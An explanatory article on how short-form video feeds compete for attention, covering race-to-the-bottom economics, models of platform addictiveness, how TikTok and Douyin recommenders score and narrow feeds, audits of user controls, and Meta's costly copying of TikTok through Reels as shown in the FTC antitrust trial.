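# Engagement-optimised short video and the competition for user attention

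## How platforms compete for attention, and what a race to the bottom would be

Short-form video consists of vertical clips, from a few seconds to about three minutes long, that play one after another in a feed, usually on a phone. TikTok put the format at the centre of a social media app in the late 2010s, and Instagram, Facebook and YouTube then rebuilt large parts of their own apps around it. Software called a recommender system predicts how each user will engage with each available clip. Engagement means recorded behaviour such as watching, finishing, liking, commenting, sharing and returning. Ranking clips by the engagement they are likely to produce is called engagement optimisation.

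Older social networks mostly showed people what their friends had posted. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes the change since then by distinguishing connected from unconnected content. The judge adopted these terms in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an antitrust ruling in Meta's favour. Connected content comes from accounts the user has friended or followed, and unconnected content comes from any other account. All of Meta's short videos, which it calls Reels, are unconnected. The distinction matters for competition because a friend's posts are a reason to open the particular app that the friend uses, whereas a stranger's clip could be on any app. Creators often upload the same video to TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube.

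Critics call the spread of these feeds a race to the bottom. The phrase makes two claims, either of which could be true without the other: that competition between platforms drives the spread, and that users are worse off for it.

### Why minutes are worth money

Facebook and Instagram have never charged for their ordinary service. In *Attention Capitalism* (2026), law professor John Newman describes firms as supplying everyday digital products in exchange for users' attention. The firms then sell that attention to advertisers. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) reports that advertising brought in 96.69% of Meta's revenue in the last quarter of 2024. Meta's yearly advertising revenue grew from $80 million in 2009 to $161 billion in 2024.

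Meta auctions advertising places in each user's feed, and the share of posts that are advertisements is called the "ad load". A platform's income from one person is therefore roughly the minutes that person spends, times the advertisements seen per minute, times the price of each advertisement. A company can try to raise any of the three. Raising the ad load reduces use somewhat, but when Facebook withheld all advertisements from a small group of users, they spent only 7% more time on it. A company can raise the price by showing people advertisements they are more likely to act on, which accounted for the "vast majority" of Meta's projected revenue growth, according to evidence at the antitrust trial. Income can therefore grow without more minutes, but a platform loses all its income from a user who leaves for another app.

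Meta has at times set targets for how long people use its platforms. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) describes a 2015 email in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set a goal of raising users' time by 12% the following year. According to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*, lawyers at the same trial showed jurors later "milestones" for daily Instagram use to rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Zuckerberg testified that the company no longer has goals for time spent.

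Users' time is large in total but finite, and there are far more videos than anyone could watch. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) reports that more than five billion people spend over two hours a day on social media, and that TikTok alone receives about 34 million new videos daily. The Center for Humane Technology's *The Attention Economy* lists what an app competes against, including friends, family, hobbies and sleep as well as other apps. An app can gain a minute from a rival or from the rest of someone's life, and much of the economics depends on the proportion between the two.

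### How the format spread

Guerra (2026), in *The Short Video Format*, traces short clips on phones to 2013, when Vine offered six-second loops in a square frame and Snapchat offered vertical clips that vanished after a day. Instagram followed Snapchat in 2016 with 15-second Stories. TikTok, which launched in 2017 and reached the United States in 2018, made vertical clips permanent and built its whole app around them.

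The large American platforms responded to TikTok within three years. Instagram added Reels in 2020, and Facebook Reels and YouTube Shorts followed in 2021. Companies outside social media came later. Google began testing a "Short Videos" tab in its search menu in April 2024 and made it permanent in 2025. Netflix was also reported in 2025 to be testing a vertical feed in its phone app. TikTok told Australian regulators that its videos, Reels and Shorts were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable in function and user experience". TikTok also copied its rivals by adding messaging and friend-finding, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that the two apps had "met in the middle".

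The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia attributed the change in Meta's apps to six causes, only one of which was pressure from TikTok. Smartphone ownership among Americans had risen from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024. Mobile data had become fast and cheap enough for video, and recommender systems had improved a great deal. People's lists of online friends had gone stale, and people had stopped posting in public, which left fewer friends' posts to show. Dates alone therefore cannot establish that rivalry was the cause, and Facebook might well have drifted towards strangers' videos even without competitors. The court did find that Meta added Reels to defend its business, "copying TikTok to keep users on Meta's apps".

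### The race to the bottom, with numbers

From here on, a race to the bottom means competition in which each firm's best response to its rivals leaves users worse off than if all the firms had held back. The definition covers both firms' incentives and users' welfare, and an invented example helps show how one part can be met without the other.

Suppose two platforms, A and B, evenly split 100 minutes of users' time. The old format earns 1.0 per minute. Short video earns 0.8, perhaps because it has room for fewer advertisements, but it holds users' attention better. If only one platform switches to short video, it takes 70 of the 100 minutes. If both switch, they still split the time evenly, but total use rises to 110 minutes.

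| Choice | Minutes, A and B | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the old format | 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only A switches | 70 and 30 | 56 | 30 |
| Both switch | 55 and 55 | 44 | 44 |

In the table, if B keeps the old format, A raises its earnings from 50 to 56 by switching. If B has already switched, A raises them from 30 to 44. A therefore earns more by switching whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both switch and earn 44 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had kept the old format. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

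The lower earnings per minute also occur in practice. Meta puts fewer advertisements on Reels than elsewhere, and the antitrust ruling records that the company and its rivals understood that the shift was costing Meta revenue in the short term. But according to the same ruling, Meta's projected rate of return rose as its apps became more like TikTok, so the real payoff from everyone's switching may have been higher than 44.

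Whether users gain or lose from the switch depends on how much a minute of short video is worth to them. Suppose a minute of the old format is worth 1.0 to the person watching, net of whatever else they would have done with it, so that users get 100 in total before the switch. If a minute of short video is worth 0.8, they end up with 110 × 0.8 = 88, which is a race to the bottom by the definition above. If it is worth 1.1, they end up with 121, and the switch is ordinary competition of the kind economists usually welcome. The break-even value is about 0.91, and the platforms' moves, accounts and usage figures would be the same on either side of it.

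To call the spread of short video a race to the bottom is therefore to make three claims, and each can fail separately:

- Platforms take time from one another. (In the example, 20 of B's minutes move to A.) If people who leave one app mostly go for a walk, there is little to race for.
- A platform must copy whatever takes the time. (B earns 30 by holding out and 44 by giving in.) A platform that could hold its users with something different would have a way out.
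- Users lose by the result. (Their total falls from 100 to 88.) This one needs evidence about users themselves, because more minutes are compatible with 88 and with 121.

### Who holds the race view, and who does not

The best-known version of the race-to-the-bottom argument comes from the Center for Humane Technology, an American advocacy group. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, presented it to the US Senate Commerce Committee in 2019. Harris argued that attention is finite and businesses funded by advertising always want more of it, so they exploit ever more basic human weaknesses in "a race to the bottom of the brain stem". In his account, companies first used features that work like slot machines, such as pulling down a feed to refresh it, and infinite scroll, which removes natural stopping points. They then added counts of followers and likes, which tied people to the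 app through the approval of others. Later, they competed over whose algorithm could best predict what would keep a person watching.

Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center, described this competition in DW's *How TikTok-style videos keep human brains hooked on content* (2026): "If TikTok doesn't occupy your time, Facebook, Instagram or another platform will." The table shows the same problem, in which restraint by one firm protects nobody because users spend the time on other platforms.

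Zuckerberg put the opposing view to a Los Angeles jury in February 2026, in a case brought by a young woman who blamed Instagram and YouTube for harm to her mental health. *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that he defended what he called a "basic assumption" that people spend more time on a product when they get something useful out of it. Mosseri had told the same court a week earlier that decisions which earn money at the expense of people's well-being are bad for the company in the long run. The antitrust judge had already reached a similar conclusion, that Meta's move towards Reels looked like a profit-maximising company "giving its customers what they want". The judge relied on how people behaved when Meta varied what they saw, and gave little weight to surveys in which they asked for more posts from friends. But the judge was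 ruling on monopoly power, and the fact that people choose a product doesn't show that it does them good.

The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked Zuckerberg whether people tend to use a thing more if it is addictive. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg replied, and added that it did not apply. But the question is relevant, because people use both useful and addictive things more, so a rise in minutes spent on a feed cannot show which kind it is. Harris argued that "we give people what they want" hides an imbalance, because the company has a detailed model of the user's weaknesses and the user has nothing comparable. This imbalance is a reason to distrust minutes as a measure of value, but it is not in itself evidence that the value is low.

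Harris's argument also has a gap, because finite attention and advertising revenue would make a monopolist want more of users' time too. A company that owned every feed would still profit from infinite scroll. Blaming competition rather than the business model requires showing that several competing platforms behave worse than a single one would.

### What economic models predict

Scholars disagree about whether competition protects users or harms them. *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024), a review of research on manipulative design, found that some academics blame such design on a lack of competition, which leaves consumers without alternatives, while others blame fierce competition, which puts any firm that declines to exploit its customers at a disadvantage. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022), a theoretical paper on rival recommender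 systems, also describes the relationship between competition and users' well-being as ambiguous.

The model that fits the question most closely is by Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*. Each platform chooses a level of addictiveness, $d$. Raising $d$ makes the service worse to have joined, but makes each further minute on it more tempting once one is there. (One way to picture this is habit: a person who has grown used to a feed needs more of it to get the same satisfaction.) The user observes every platform's $d$, decides which platforms to join, and then divides attention among them so as to maximise

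$$\sum_k u(a_k, d_k) - C\Big(\sum_k a_k\Big), \qquad \sum_k a_k \le A.$$

Here $a_k$ is the attention given to platform $k$, $C$ is the cost of spending attention, and $A$ is the most attention the user can give. As $d$ rises, the utility $u$ falls, but the extra utility from one more unit of attention increases. A platform's income equals the attention it receives.

Competition has two opposing effects on addictiveness. It pushes addictiveness down because users can leave a bad app for another, but it also pushes it up because a platform can use addictive features to take users' time from a rival. Which effect is larger depends on how scarce attention is. When attention is so scarce that a user would spend every available minute even on a feed with no addictive features, a monopolist gains nothing by adding them and sets $d$ at zero. Two platforms facing the same user both set $d$ above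 zero, since each wants a larger share of a fixed total, and the user is strictly worse off than under monopoly. When attention is plentiful, the monopolist raises $d$ until the user is about to leave altogether, and two rivals are no more addictive than the monopolist and can be less so. Ichihashi and Kim prove no general result for the range in between.

Their illustrative formulas are $u = 1 - e^{-(a-d)}$ and $C = 0.5a$. With $A = 0.6$, the monopolist chooses zero addictiveness ($d = 0$) and the user's net benefit is about 0.15. With two platforms, $d$ is about 0.07 and the benefit drops to 0.11. When $A$ doubles to 1.2, the order reverses. The monopolist chooses a $d$ of about 0.31, which leaves the user no net benefit, while two rivals choose about 0.21 and leave the user 0.05.

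So the model gives the critics a mechanism, in which rivalry makes feeds more addictive when gripping design mostly moves minutes between apps and adds few new ones. Adding platforms has much the same effect as reducing the user's time, because more platforms are dividing it. The condition is unnecessary if addictive technology is expensive enough to build. Competition then raises addictiveness however much attention there is, and the platforms would earn more under a collective cap, for much the same reason that A and B would both rather have 50 than 44. Ichihashi and Kim compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders overgraze a shared pasture, although users, unlike a pasture, can leave.

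In one variation of the model, the feature that holds people's attention also makes the service better for them, and competition then improves quality whatever the other numbers are. This is the case in which a minute of short video is worth 1.1. The model therefore can't show whether short video is bad, because it assumes a bad feature and is used to work out which platforms would adopt it. Another variation replaces advertising with a fixed price for joining. Addictiveness then falls to zero, but users can still end up worse off than with free, more addictive apps because of what they pay.

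Platforms may also respond to an addictive rival without becoming more addictive. In *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024), one platform switches to content that lengthens each visit but makes people less likely to return. Its competitor may respond by giving up profit to show fewer advertisements, and can cut them so much that people use it more than they did before.

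Ichihashi and Kim's results all assume that users know how addictive each app is and consider this before joining. Banchio and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, a dominant platform and a weaker entrant each decide how much harmful content to show, meaning content that lowers well-being while raising time spent. Only some users foresee the harm when they choose a platform. If few do, the dominant platform fills its feed with harmful content for those who don't, the users who foresee the harm go to the entrant, and users are exactly as well off as they would be under monopoly. If many foresee it and the dominant platform's advantage is large, competition makes users better off.

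With the same large advantage and a middling share of foresighted users, competition makes the dominant platform worse. A monopolist would clean up its feed somewhat to keep those users. If an entrant is competing for them, the dominant platform would have to clean up much further, so it does better to let most of them go and exploit whoever remains. Users who leave, as people who dislike their feeds are usually advised to do, can therefore make the platform worse for those who stay, because it had been keeping its feed cleaner to retain the users who left.

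## TikTok's For You feed: how a short-video recommender works

TikTok's recommender system fills the For You page, the app's main feed. People spend more than 70% of their TikTok time there, according to evidence before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The engineers of a feed like this decide which user responses to predict and how much each should count, and any addictiveness results from those decisions. Ichihashi and Kim's model of competing platforms simplifies this by having each platform set its addictiveness directly, as a single variable.

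### From a hundred million clips to the next one

TikTok describes the steps in an undated introduction for users. Software and human reviewers first check uploads, and only clips that pass and suit a broad audience can enter the feed. Clips from users under 16 are not eligible. That still leaves far too many clips to examine closely for every user. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, receives more than a hundred million submissions a day, according to *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序 平台首次发布可交互的算法科普演示* (心月, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu.

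The recommender first cuts the pool of videos down to a set of candidates, using a method that needs little computation. Douyin uses a two-tower model for this, according to Pandaily's *Douyin's Algorithm Transparency Drive* (2025), which draws on the company's own disclosures. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and another turns each video into a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a rough measure of fit. A video's list doesn't depend on who is watching, so the system can compute it in advance and look up the closest matches quickly. TikTok's introduction describes the same idea more simply. If a stranger engaged with two videos that you also engaged with, the system may predict that you'll engage with a third one the stranger liked.

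A slower, more precise model then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each candidate in particular ways. The responses TikTok predicts include liking, sharing, commenting, finishing, skipping, following the author, tapping the soundtrack, pressing "Not interested" and watching for a certain length of time. The model uses the user's recent behaviour, region, language and device, and details of the clip such as its length, sound and hashtags. Douyin adds an "interest clock" that adjusts the predictions for the time of day.

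The software can do all this without understanding what a clip is about. Douyin's website describes the process as finding correlations between behaviour and features of the content, "rather than understanding the content itself" (reported by Feng in *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*). Whether a video is accurate or good for the viewer affects these predictions only to the extent that it changes what people do.

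The system combines the predictions into one score per clip and sorts the clips by score. A last check replaces clips that too closely resemble their neighbours, for instance by using the same sound. Some fixed rules also apply, such as one that guarantees a share of videos from the user's region. The user's reaction, whether watching or swiping, becomes new data. Douyin says its recommendations can change within minutes.

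Some of this division into stages may be disappearing. Kuaishou, Douyin's main Chinese rival, described in its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) a single model that generates recommendations directly instead of retrieving candidates and ranking them in separate steps. At the time, the model handled about a quarter of the requests on Kuaishou's apps, and it raised time spent in the main app by 0.54%. Engineers at this scale work for gains of that size. The report also emphasises how many days a week people come back, which matters for a later argument.

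### The score

The best-known formula for a TikTok score is history by now. In 2021 an employee leaked an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101" to the *New York Times*. Gizmodo reproduced the formula and reported that TikTok had confirmed the document as genuine, an explanation for staff without technical training:

$$P_{\text{like}}V_{\text{like}} + P_{\text{comment}}V_{\text{comment}} + E_{\text{playtime}}V_{\text{playtime}} + P_{\text{play}}V_{\text{play}}$$

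The newspaper didn't define the terms. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, a commentary on the leak, reads each $P$ as the predicted probability of an action, $E$ as the expected playing time, and each $V$ as the value the company puts on that action. The leaked document called the equation "highly simplified" and said the real one followed the same logic.

In 2025, during a government campaign against the misuse of algorithms, Douyin disclosed a formula with the same structure, which multiplies the probability of each action by a "value weight". The list of actions has grown to include opening the comments, returning to a saved video, and searching for related material afterwards. Neither account gives the weights.

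In an invented example that shows how much the weights matter, a like is worth 10 points, a comment 20, finishing the clip 3, and each second of watching 0.1. The system has one slot to fill and two candidates, a 15-second gag and a longer explainer.

| | Gag: prediction | Gag: points | Explainer: prediction | Explainer: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like (10) | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Comment (20) | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
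| Finish (3) | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Seconds watched (0.1 each) | 14 | 1.4 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Total | | 5.0 | | 4.9 |

The gag ranks first only because the user is more likely to finish it. The user is more likely to like and comment on the explainer, and will probably watch it for twice as long. The recommender could also predict the probability that the user would say afterwards that the clip was worth the time, and give that prediction a weight of 2. If the probability is 0.3 for the gag and 0.7 for the explainer, the totals become 5.6 and 6.3, and the explainer ranks first. Any weight above 0.25 would put it first.

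Engineers can check the predictions in the table against what users go on to do, but data can't settle the weights, because whether a comment should be worth twenty points or two depends on what the company wants. Gizmodo quotes the leaked document as naming more daily active users as the "ultimate goal", which the company pursued through two measures, time spent and "retention", meaning whether a user comes back. Smith's *How TikTok reads your mind*, the original newspaper report, lists four broader goals from the same document: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value.

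Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, told the *New York Times* that most of what he had seen of TikTok's recommender "seems pretty normal". If he was right, rivals had no secret method to discover, and the stream of user reactions that the recommender relies on would have been harder to copy than the method itself.

### Why short clips suit the method, and what length does to the score

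An hour of 15-second clips gives the recommender 240 reactions to learn from, compared with six from an hour of ten-minute videos. *What Makes TikTok Tick* points out this advantage. The system can also record where a viewer got bored or skipped ahead in a long video, but that detail still covers only six videos. To find out which of twenty subjects interest a new user, the system could test each one a dozen times in an hour of short clips, but could test only six of them with long videos. Swiping away after a second also counts as a reaction, so the system learns even faster from a user who dislikes most of what it shows.

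This gives a platform a reason to adopt short video regardless of whether users prefer it. A company that stays with long videos gets less information from each hour users watch, so its recommendations improve more slowly than its rival's.

Video length also distorts the predictions. Nobody can watch a 15-second clip for a minute unless it loops, so software trained to predict seconds watched will learn that long videos get more seconds before it learns anything about taste. Suppose everyone finishes a 15-second clip, while the average viewer abandons a three-minute video after 30 seconds. Ranking by seconds watched puts the three-minute video ahead, 30 to 15. Ranking by the share watched puts the clip ahead, 100% to 17%, but can favour very short clips over longer videos that hold people's attention. A three-minute video that people watch for two minutes scores 67% and loses to any clip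 so short that people don't bother to skip it.

When 15-second clips filled Douyin, its recommender mostly optimised for completion. Pandaily reports that the company began optimising for many objectives at once as longer videos arrived. Cognitive Technology Team's *Understanding Douyin's Recommendation Algorithm*, a summary of the company's own explanation, acknowledges that the older approach of ranking only by the likelihood of a response can hurt good medium-length videos, because fewer people finish them. The value weights are supposed to compensate for this.

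Engineers can remove part of the distortion by comparing videos of similar length. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) describes a method used at Kuaishou. It groups videos by length, predicts where a user's watch time will rank within the group, such as in the top tenth or near the middle, and then converts that rank into seconds. This improves the prediction, but someone still has to decide how 14 seconds of a gag compare with 30 seconds of an explanation.

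The score in the invented example ranks clips for a single slot and does not account for their length. Ten minutes has room for about 43 gags at 14 seconds each, which would collect some 240 points even with the "worth the time" question included. Twenty explainers would collect 126 in the same time. A system built to maximise points over a whole session would therefore favour the gags again, unless its designers had chosen the weights to account for clip length.

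### How a feed narrows

If a recommender only showed people the kinds of videos they had already responded to, it would collect no data on what else they might like. Engineers call using known interests exploitation and testing new ones exploration, and any working feed mixes the two.

Without exploration, a recommender can turn a slight preference into a feed dominated by one subject. Suppose a user finishes 60% of cooking clips and 50% of football clips, and the system sets each day's mix in proportion to the number of clips finished in each subject the day before. If the feed starts evenly split, cooking fills 86% of it after ten days and more than 97% after twenty. The user's taste hasn't changed, but football's share keeps shrinking because the feed shows fewer football clips each day, which leaves fewer for the user to finish. If the system instead reserves a fifth of the slots for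 clips drawn evenly from both subjects, cooking's share settles at about 66%. The proportion of slots reserved for exploration can therefore affect how narrow a feed becomes more than the user's taste does.

TikTok and Douyin both say they take steps to vary their recommendations. TikTok has its similarity check, and the 2021 document suggested marking down subjects a user had already watched that day, to avoid boredom. Douyin's public demonstration of its algorithm has a slider that makes the recommendations more varied by adding randomness, but the demonstration doesn't show how much randomness the real app uses.

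Kim and Lee (2026), in *WATCHLENS*, ran a small experiment that bears on whether a platform seeking more watch time would want less varied recommendations. Thirty university students used a TikTok-like site for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. The site had 1,000 popular clips in five categories. For two days, it recommended more clips from the category a student was already watching, and for the other two it drew evenly on all five. Half the students got the varied version first. Median total watch time per session was 1,079 seconds with similar clips and 700 with varied ones. Students left the site at about the same rate either way, but they went back to the main feed more often when recommendations were varied.

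The difference is large, about 54%, and suggests narrowing. But the test lasted only four days, and students clicked on the next clip instead of swiping to it. Users might take weeks to get bored with one subject. A four-day test would miss this, but it could give a company that measures return visits a commercial reason to offer variety, which is presumably why TikTok's engineers worried about boredom.

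### How much of the feed comes from past behaviour

Outsiders have two main ways to study the feed. They can run automated accounts, which allow controlled comparisons but involve no real people, or they can ask users to donate their records.

*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many of the videos TikTok shows users follow from their earlier behaviour. The researchers used records donated by 347 people, since European law entitles users to a copy of their data. They examined the first 1,000 videos for each of the 220 people whose records held at least that many. They counted a video as exploitation if it was linked to the user's past behaviour, for example if it shared a hashtag with a recently liked video or came from an author whose work the user had just watched to the end. A little over half of the videos met this test, but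 some did so by chance. When the researchers shuffled videos between users, about 20% still passed, as did 31% of the videos shown to software accounts that behaved at random. After allowing for chance links, the researchers estimated that between 30% and 50% of videos followed from earlier behaviour.

So at least half of an average new user's feed had no visible connection with what that person had done before. This suggests that the feed does more than exploit users' known weaknesses. The measure may also understate personalisation, because hashtags and authors are rough indicators, and two videos can appeal to the same taste without sharing either. The share levelled off after roughly the first 100 videos.

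If an account watches only videos on one subject, even a rare subject can fill almost half of its For You feed within 200 videos. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with software accounts on the phone app, whereas most earlier audits had used TikTok's website. Each account searched for one subject, watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching those on the subject and skipping the rest within two seconds. Cooking came to fill 44.5% of the feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. Sports betting also reached 44.5% and fitness reached 38%, each against a baseline of 1.5%. Real users are less single-minded, so these figures are closer to a ceiling than to a typical feed. At 15 seconds each, 200 videos take 50 minutes to watch, and someone who skips most of them would get through them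 sooner.

An earlier *Wall Street Journal* test with more than 100 automated accounts found that TikTok identified most of their assigned interests in under two hours. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) says that Amnesty International's researchers reported going from a few sad videos to a stream that included suicidal thoughts in less than an hour. TikTok disputes such findings.

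Researchers disagree about which actions most affect personalisation. The *Wall Street Journal* concluded that time spent on a video counted most, along with rewatching and pausing. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022), by Boeker and Urman, ranked following an account first and liking second. Vombatkere and colleagues agreed with Boeker and Urman. The quarter of their users with the most personalised feeds liked 14% of videos, and 30% of what they saw came from accounts they followed. In the least personalised quarter, those figures were 3% and 2%. The two groups differed much less in how much of a video they watched, at 93% and 84% of its length.

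That comparison is partly circular. One way a video could count as personalised was by having a link to a video the user had liked or an account they followed, so people who liked and followed a lot were bound to score higher. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), which repeated earlier tests, found that watching was the only action that made a test account's feed less like an untouched account's, by about 2% at most. It suggests that TikTok's website may not pass likes and follows to the recommender, which could explain the conflicting results. TikTok also keeps changing the system, and the paper found that results from older audits reproduced poorly. Any ranking of signals is best read as applying to one version of TikTok on one kind of device.

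### Whether "Not interested" works

In November 2026, a TikTok representative responded to a preliminary EU finding about harmful "rabbit holes" by saying that the company gave users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. Kaplan and colleagues had tested that control a few months earlier. The most direct control is "Not interested", although users have to hold a finger on the video or open the "Share" menu to find it.

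The researchers needed accounts with identical histories, so that any later difference would come from the control alone. They recorded the data that one trained account had sent to TikTok and replayed it from fresh accounts, which then received about as many cooking videos as the original. The copies then behaved differently for another 200 videos. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not interested". The researchers couldn't statistically distinguish this last share from that of an account with no history.

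So the button does work, although users often report that it does nothing. It worked even though the accounts watched each cooking clip before rejecting it, which should have given the recommender mixed signals. The result was less reliable over 15 further runs on the three subjects. The button worked better than skipping in ten runs and equally well in the other five.

Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts stop objecting to the subject and start watching it again. They counted a "relapse" when such an account was shown significantly more of the subject than a twin that kept objecting. Accounts that had objected only by skipping videos relapsed in all five cooking runs, four of five fitness runs and two of five betting runs. Relapses were rarer among accounts that had used "Not interested".

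How bad this is depends on what one thinks the button is for. TikTok could fairly reply that a user who watches cooking videos to the end has changed their mind, and that the feed should respond. That seems right for cooking. The recommender gets the same data when someone trying to avoid betting clips watches them to the end in a moment of weakness, but the button was meant to guard against such moments, and two hundred earlier refusals may then count for little.

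TikTok's own reporting does little to show how well its controls work for users. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks they create each year, and *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) examines TikTok's assessment for 2025. TikTok's assessment treats the For You feed as a risk that applies across every category. Its remedies include a tool for managing topics, keyword filters, and "dispersion", which means spacing out videos on subjects such as extreme dieting. It states that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered a keyword or hashtag by March 2025, but as Chapman and Steinberg point out, this number doesn't show whether the filters work. A figure like Kaplan and colleagues' 4.75% would have been more useful, and TikTok is much better placed to produce one than a university team using simulated phones.

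### What people do and what they want

Recommenders learn from behaviour, on the assumption that people watch what they want to watch. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan drop that assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a user has impulsive and reflective preferences that can conflict over whether to watch another item, and the platform has data only on whether the user continued.

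A simple model shows why a longer session doesn't necessarily mean a better feed. After each clip, the user continues on impulse with probability $p$. Otherwise, the user stops to think, and leaves if the feed isn't worth the time. For a feed that isn't worth it, the average session lasts $1/(1-p)$ clips, which is 10 clips when $p$ is 0.9. If engineers make a change that raises $p$ to 0.95, the average rises to 20 clips. They will measure a doubling in engagement, though the user has gained nothing and lost the extra time. Making the clips more worthwhile might have lengthened the session by the same amount.

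The argument is uncomfortable because Kleinberg and his co-authors assume a platform whose only goal is to make users better off by their own reflective standards. It can still make them worse off because it measures success by engagement. Removing the advertisements wouldn't fix that. In their model, engagement can also climb steadily until users abruptly quit. But some changes to a feed raise both engagement and well-being, so the model doesn't imply that engagement is always misleading.

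Different kinds of engagement can also favour different clips. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Model of Message Sensation Value in Short Video Multimodal Features*, had about 1,000 people rate 1,200 Instagram Reels on public issues for how arousing, novel and dramatic they were. They used the ratings to build software that scores how stimulating a clip is. Clips with higher scores felt more intense to viewers, but likes, comments and shares peaked at moderate scores. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a formula that rewards likes would fill a feed with different clips than one that rewards stimulation.

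Platforms can reasonably answer the charge that they mistake impulse for preference, because they don't rank videos only on immediate reactions. TikTok was already tracking retention in 2021, Kuaishou counts the days on which people return, and Douyin predicts some actions that happen long after a clip ends. People who regret their evenings on an app may stop opening it, so tracking whether they return gives a company some information about regret. There is some evidence that people do leave for this reason. Chapman and Steinberg cite a plaintiffs' expert in the American lawsuits who said TikTok's internal studies found that 50% of former users named time management as an issue and 23% said they had spent too much time on the app.

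Retention figures don't distinguish people who return gladly from people who regret the time but return anyway, out of habit or because friends send them clips there. Regret lowers retention only when it is strong enough to make people stop returning, so retention is least reliable as a measure of regret for the users critics worry about most.

Asking viewers directly supplies information that their behaviour lacks. YouTube has said that it surveys viewers about whether a video was worth their time, and trains a model on the answers to predict what everyone else would have said. This prediction is the extra term that put the explainer ahead of the gag, and it shows that the problem Kleinberg and his co-authors describe can be reduced. How much it helps depends on its weight. A company could truthfully say that its ranking uses surveys while giving them a weight of only 0.1, at which the gag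 would still come first.

The question also has to cover the right stretch of time. Someone could honestly answer that each of forty clips was worth fifteen seconds and still regret spending ten minutes watching them. A platform could ask about the whole session instead, but then its engineers would have to work out which of the forty clips to show less of.

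## Instagram and Facebook Reels: copying a rival to keep users

TikTok's recommender used fairly ordinary methods, so a company with enough users and engineers could build a similar one, as Meta did for Reels. An antitrust case later made Meta's internal research on TikTok public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, sued Meta in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It argued that Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking", a market it limited to Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. After a trial of more than six weeks, Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in November 2025 that Meta also competes with TikTok and YouTube and has no monopoly.

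To decide the case, Boasberg had to determine whether people use TikTok and YouTube in place of Facebook and Instagram. The first claim of the race to the bottom depends on the same question. The trial record is the best available evidence, but it came mostly from Meta, which had an incentive to make its rivals look threatening because it was accused of monopoly. Meta's experts ran or analysed most of the experiments, while the FTC offered no measurements of substitution. Figures that Meta's staff compiled before the suit are less open to suspicion.

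### What TikTok took from Meta

In 2019, before TikTok was widely used in the United States, Meta estimated that TikTok accounted for almost a quarter of the user time Instagram lost that year. A document for Meta's board said that use of the company's apps in the first half of 2020 was 5% below expectations, partly because of TikTok, and forecast that TikTok's growth would cost Meta $3 billion in advertising revenue.

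By May 2021, Meta estimated that TikTok was reducing active users' time on Facebook by 4–7% and on Instagram by 4–5%. Those averages included many people who had never downloaded TikTok. Among Facebook users who had, the estimated reduction was 17–26%. Boasberg reasoned that the effect today is probably closer to the higher range, because TikTok's monthly American users have risen from 93 million in 2020 to more than 170 million. That may overstate the effect, since the first people to download a new app are often the most willing to leave an old one, and later users may have cut their Facebook time by less. Reels has probably also won back some of the lost time.

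### What Meta built in reply

Alex Schultz, Meta's chief marketing officer, testified that executives met for dinner about once a month, and that Mosseri had to begin each dinner by reporting on TikTok's growth and what Instagram was doing about it. "We analyze the hell out of them," Schultz said of TikTok.

Copying TikTok was expensive for Meta. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the company had to train and run a large recommendation model, redesign its video player, rework its apps around the format and give creators the means to make clips. It spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024, or 2.5% of its advertising revenue, and expected to spend $4.5 billion in 2025. TikTok's staff estimated that the shift would also cost Meta 6% of its advertising revenue in 2022, because Reels carried fewer advertisements.

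Meta measured the effect of Reels by giving it to most Instagram users and withholding it from a control group. Users with Reels spent 48% more time on Instagram, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Mosseri testified that he could think of nothing else that had changed time spent nearly as much. A similar test on Facebook had similar results.

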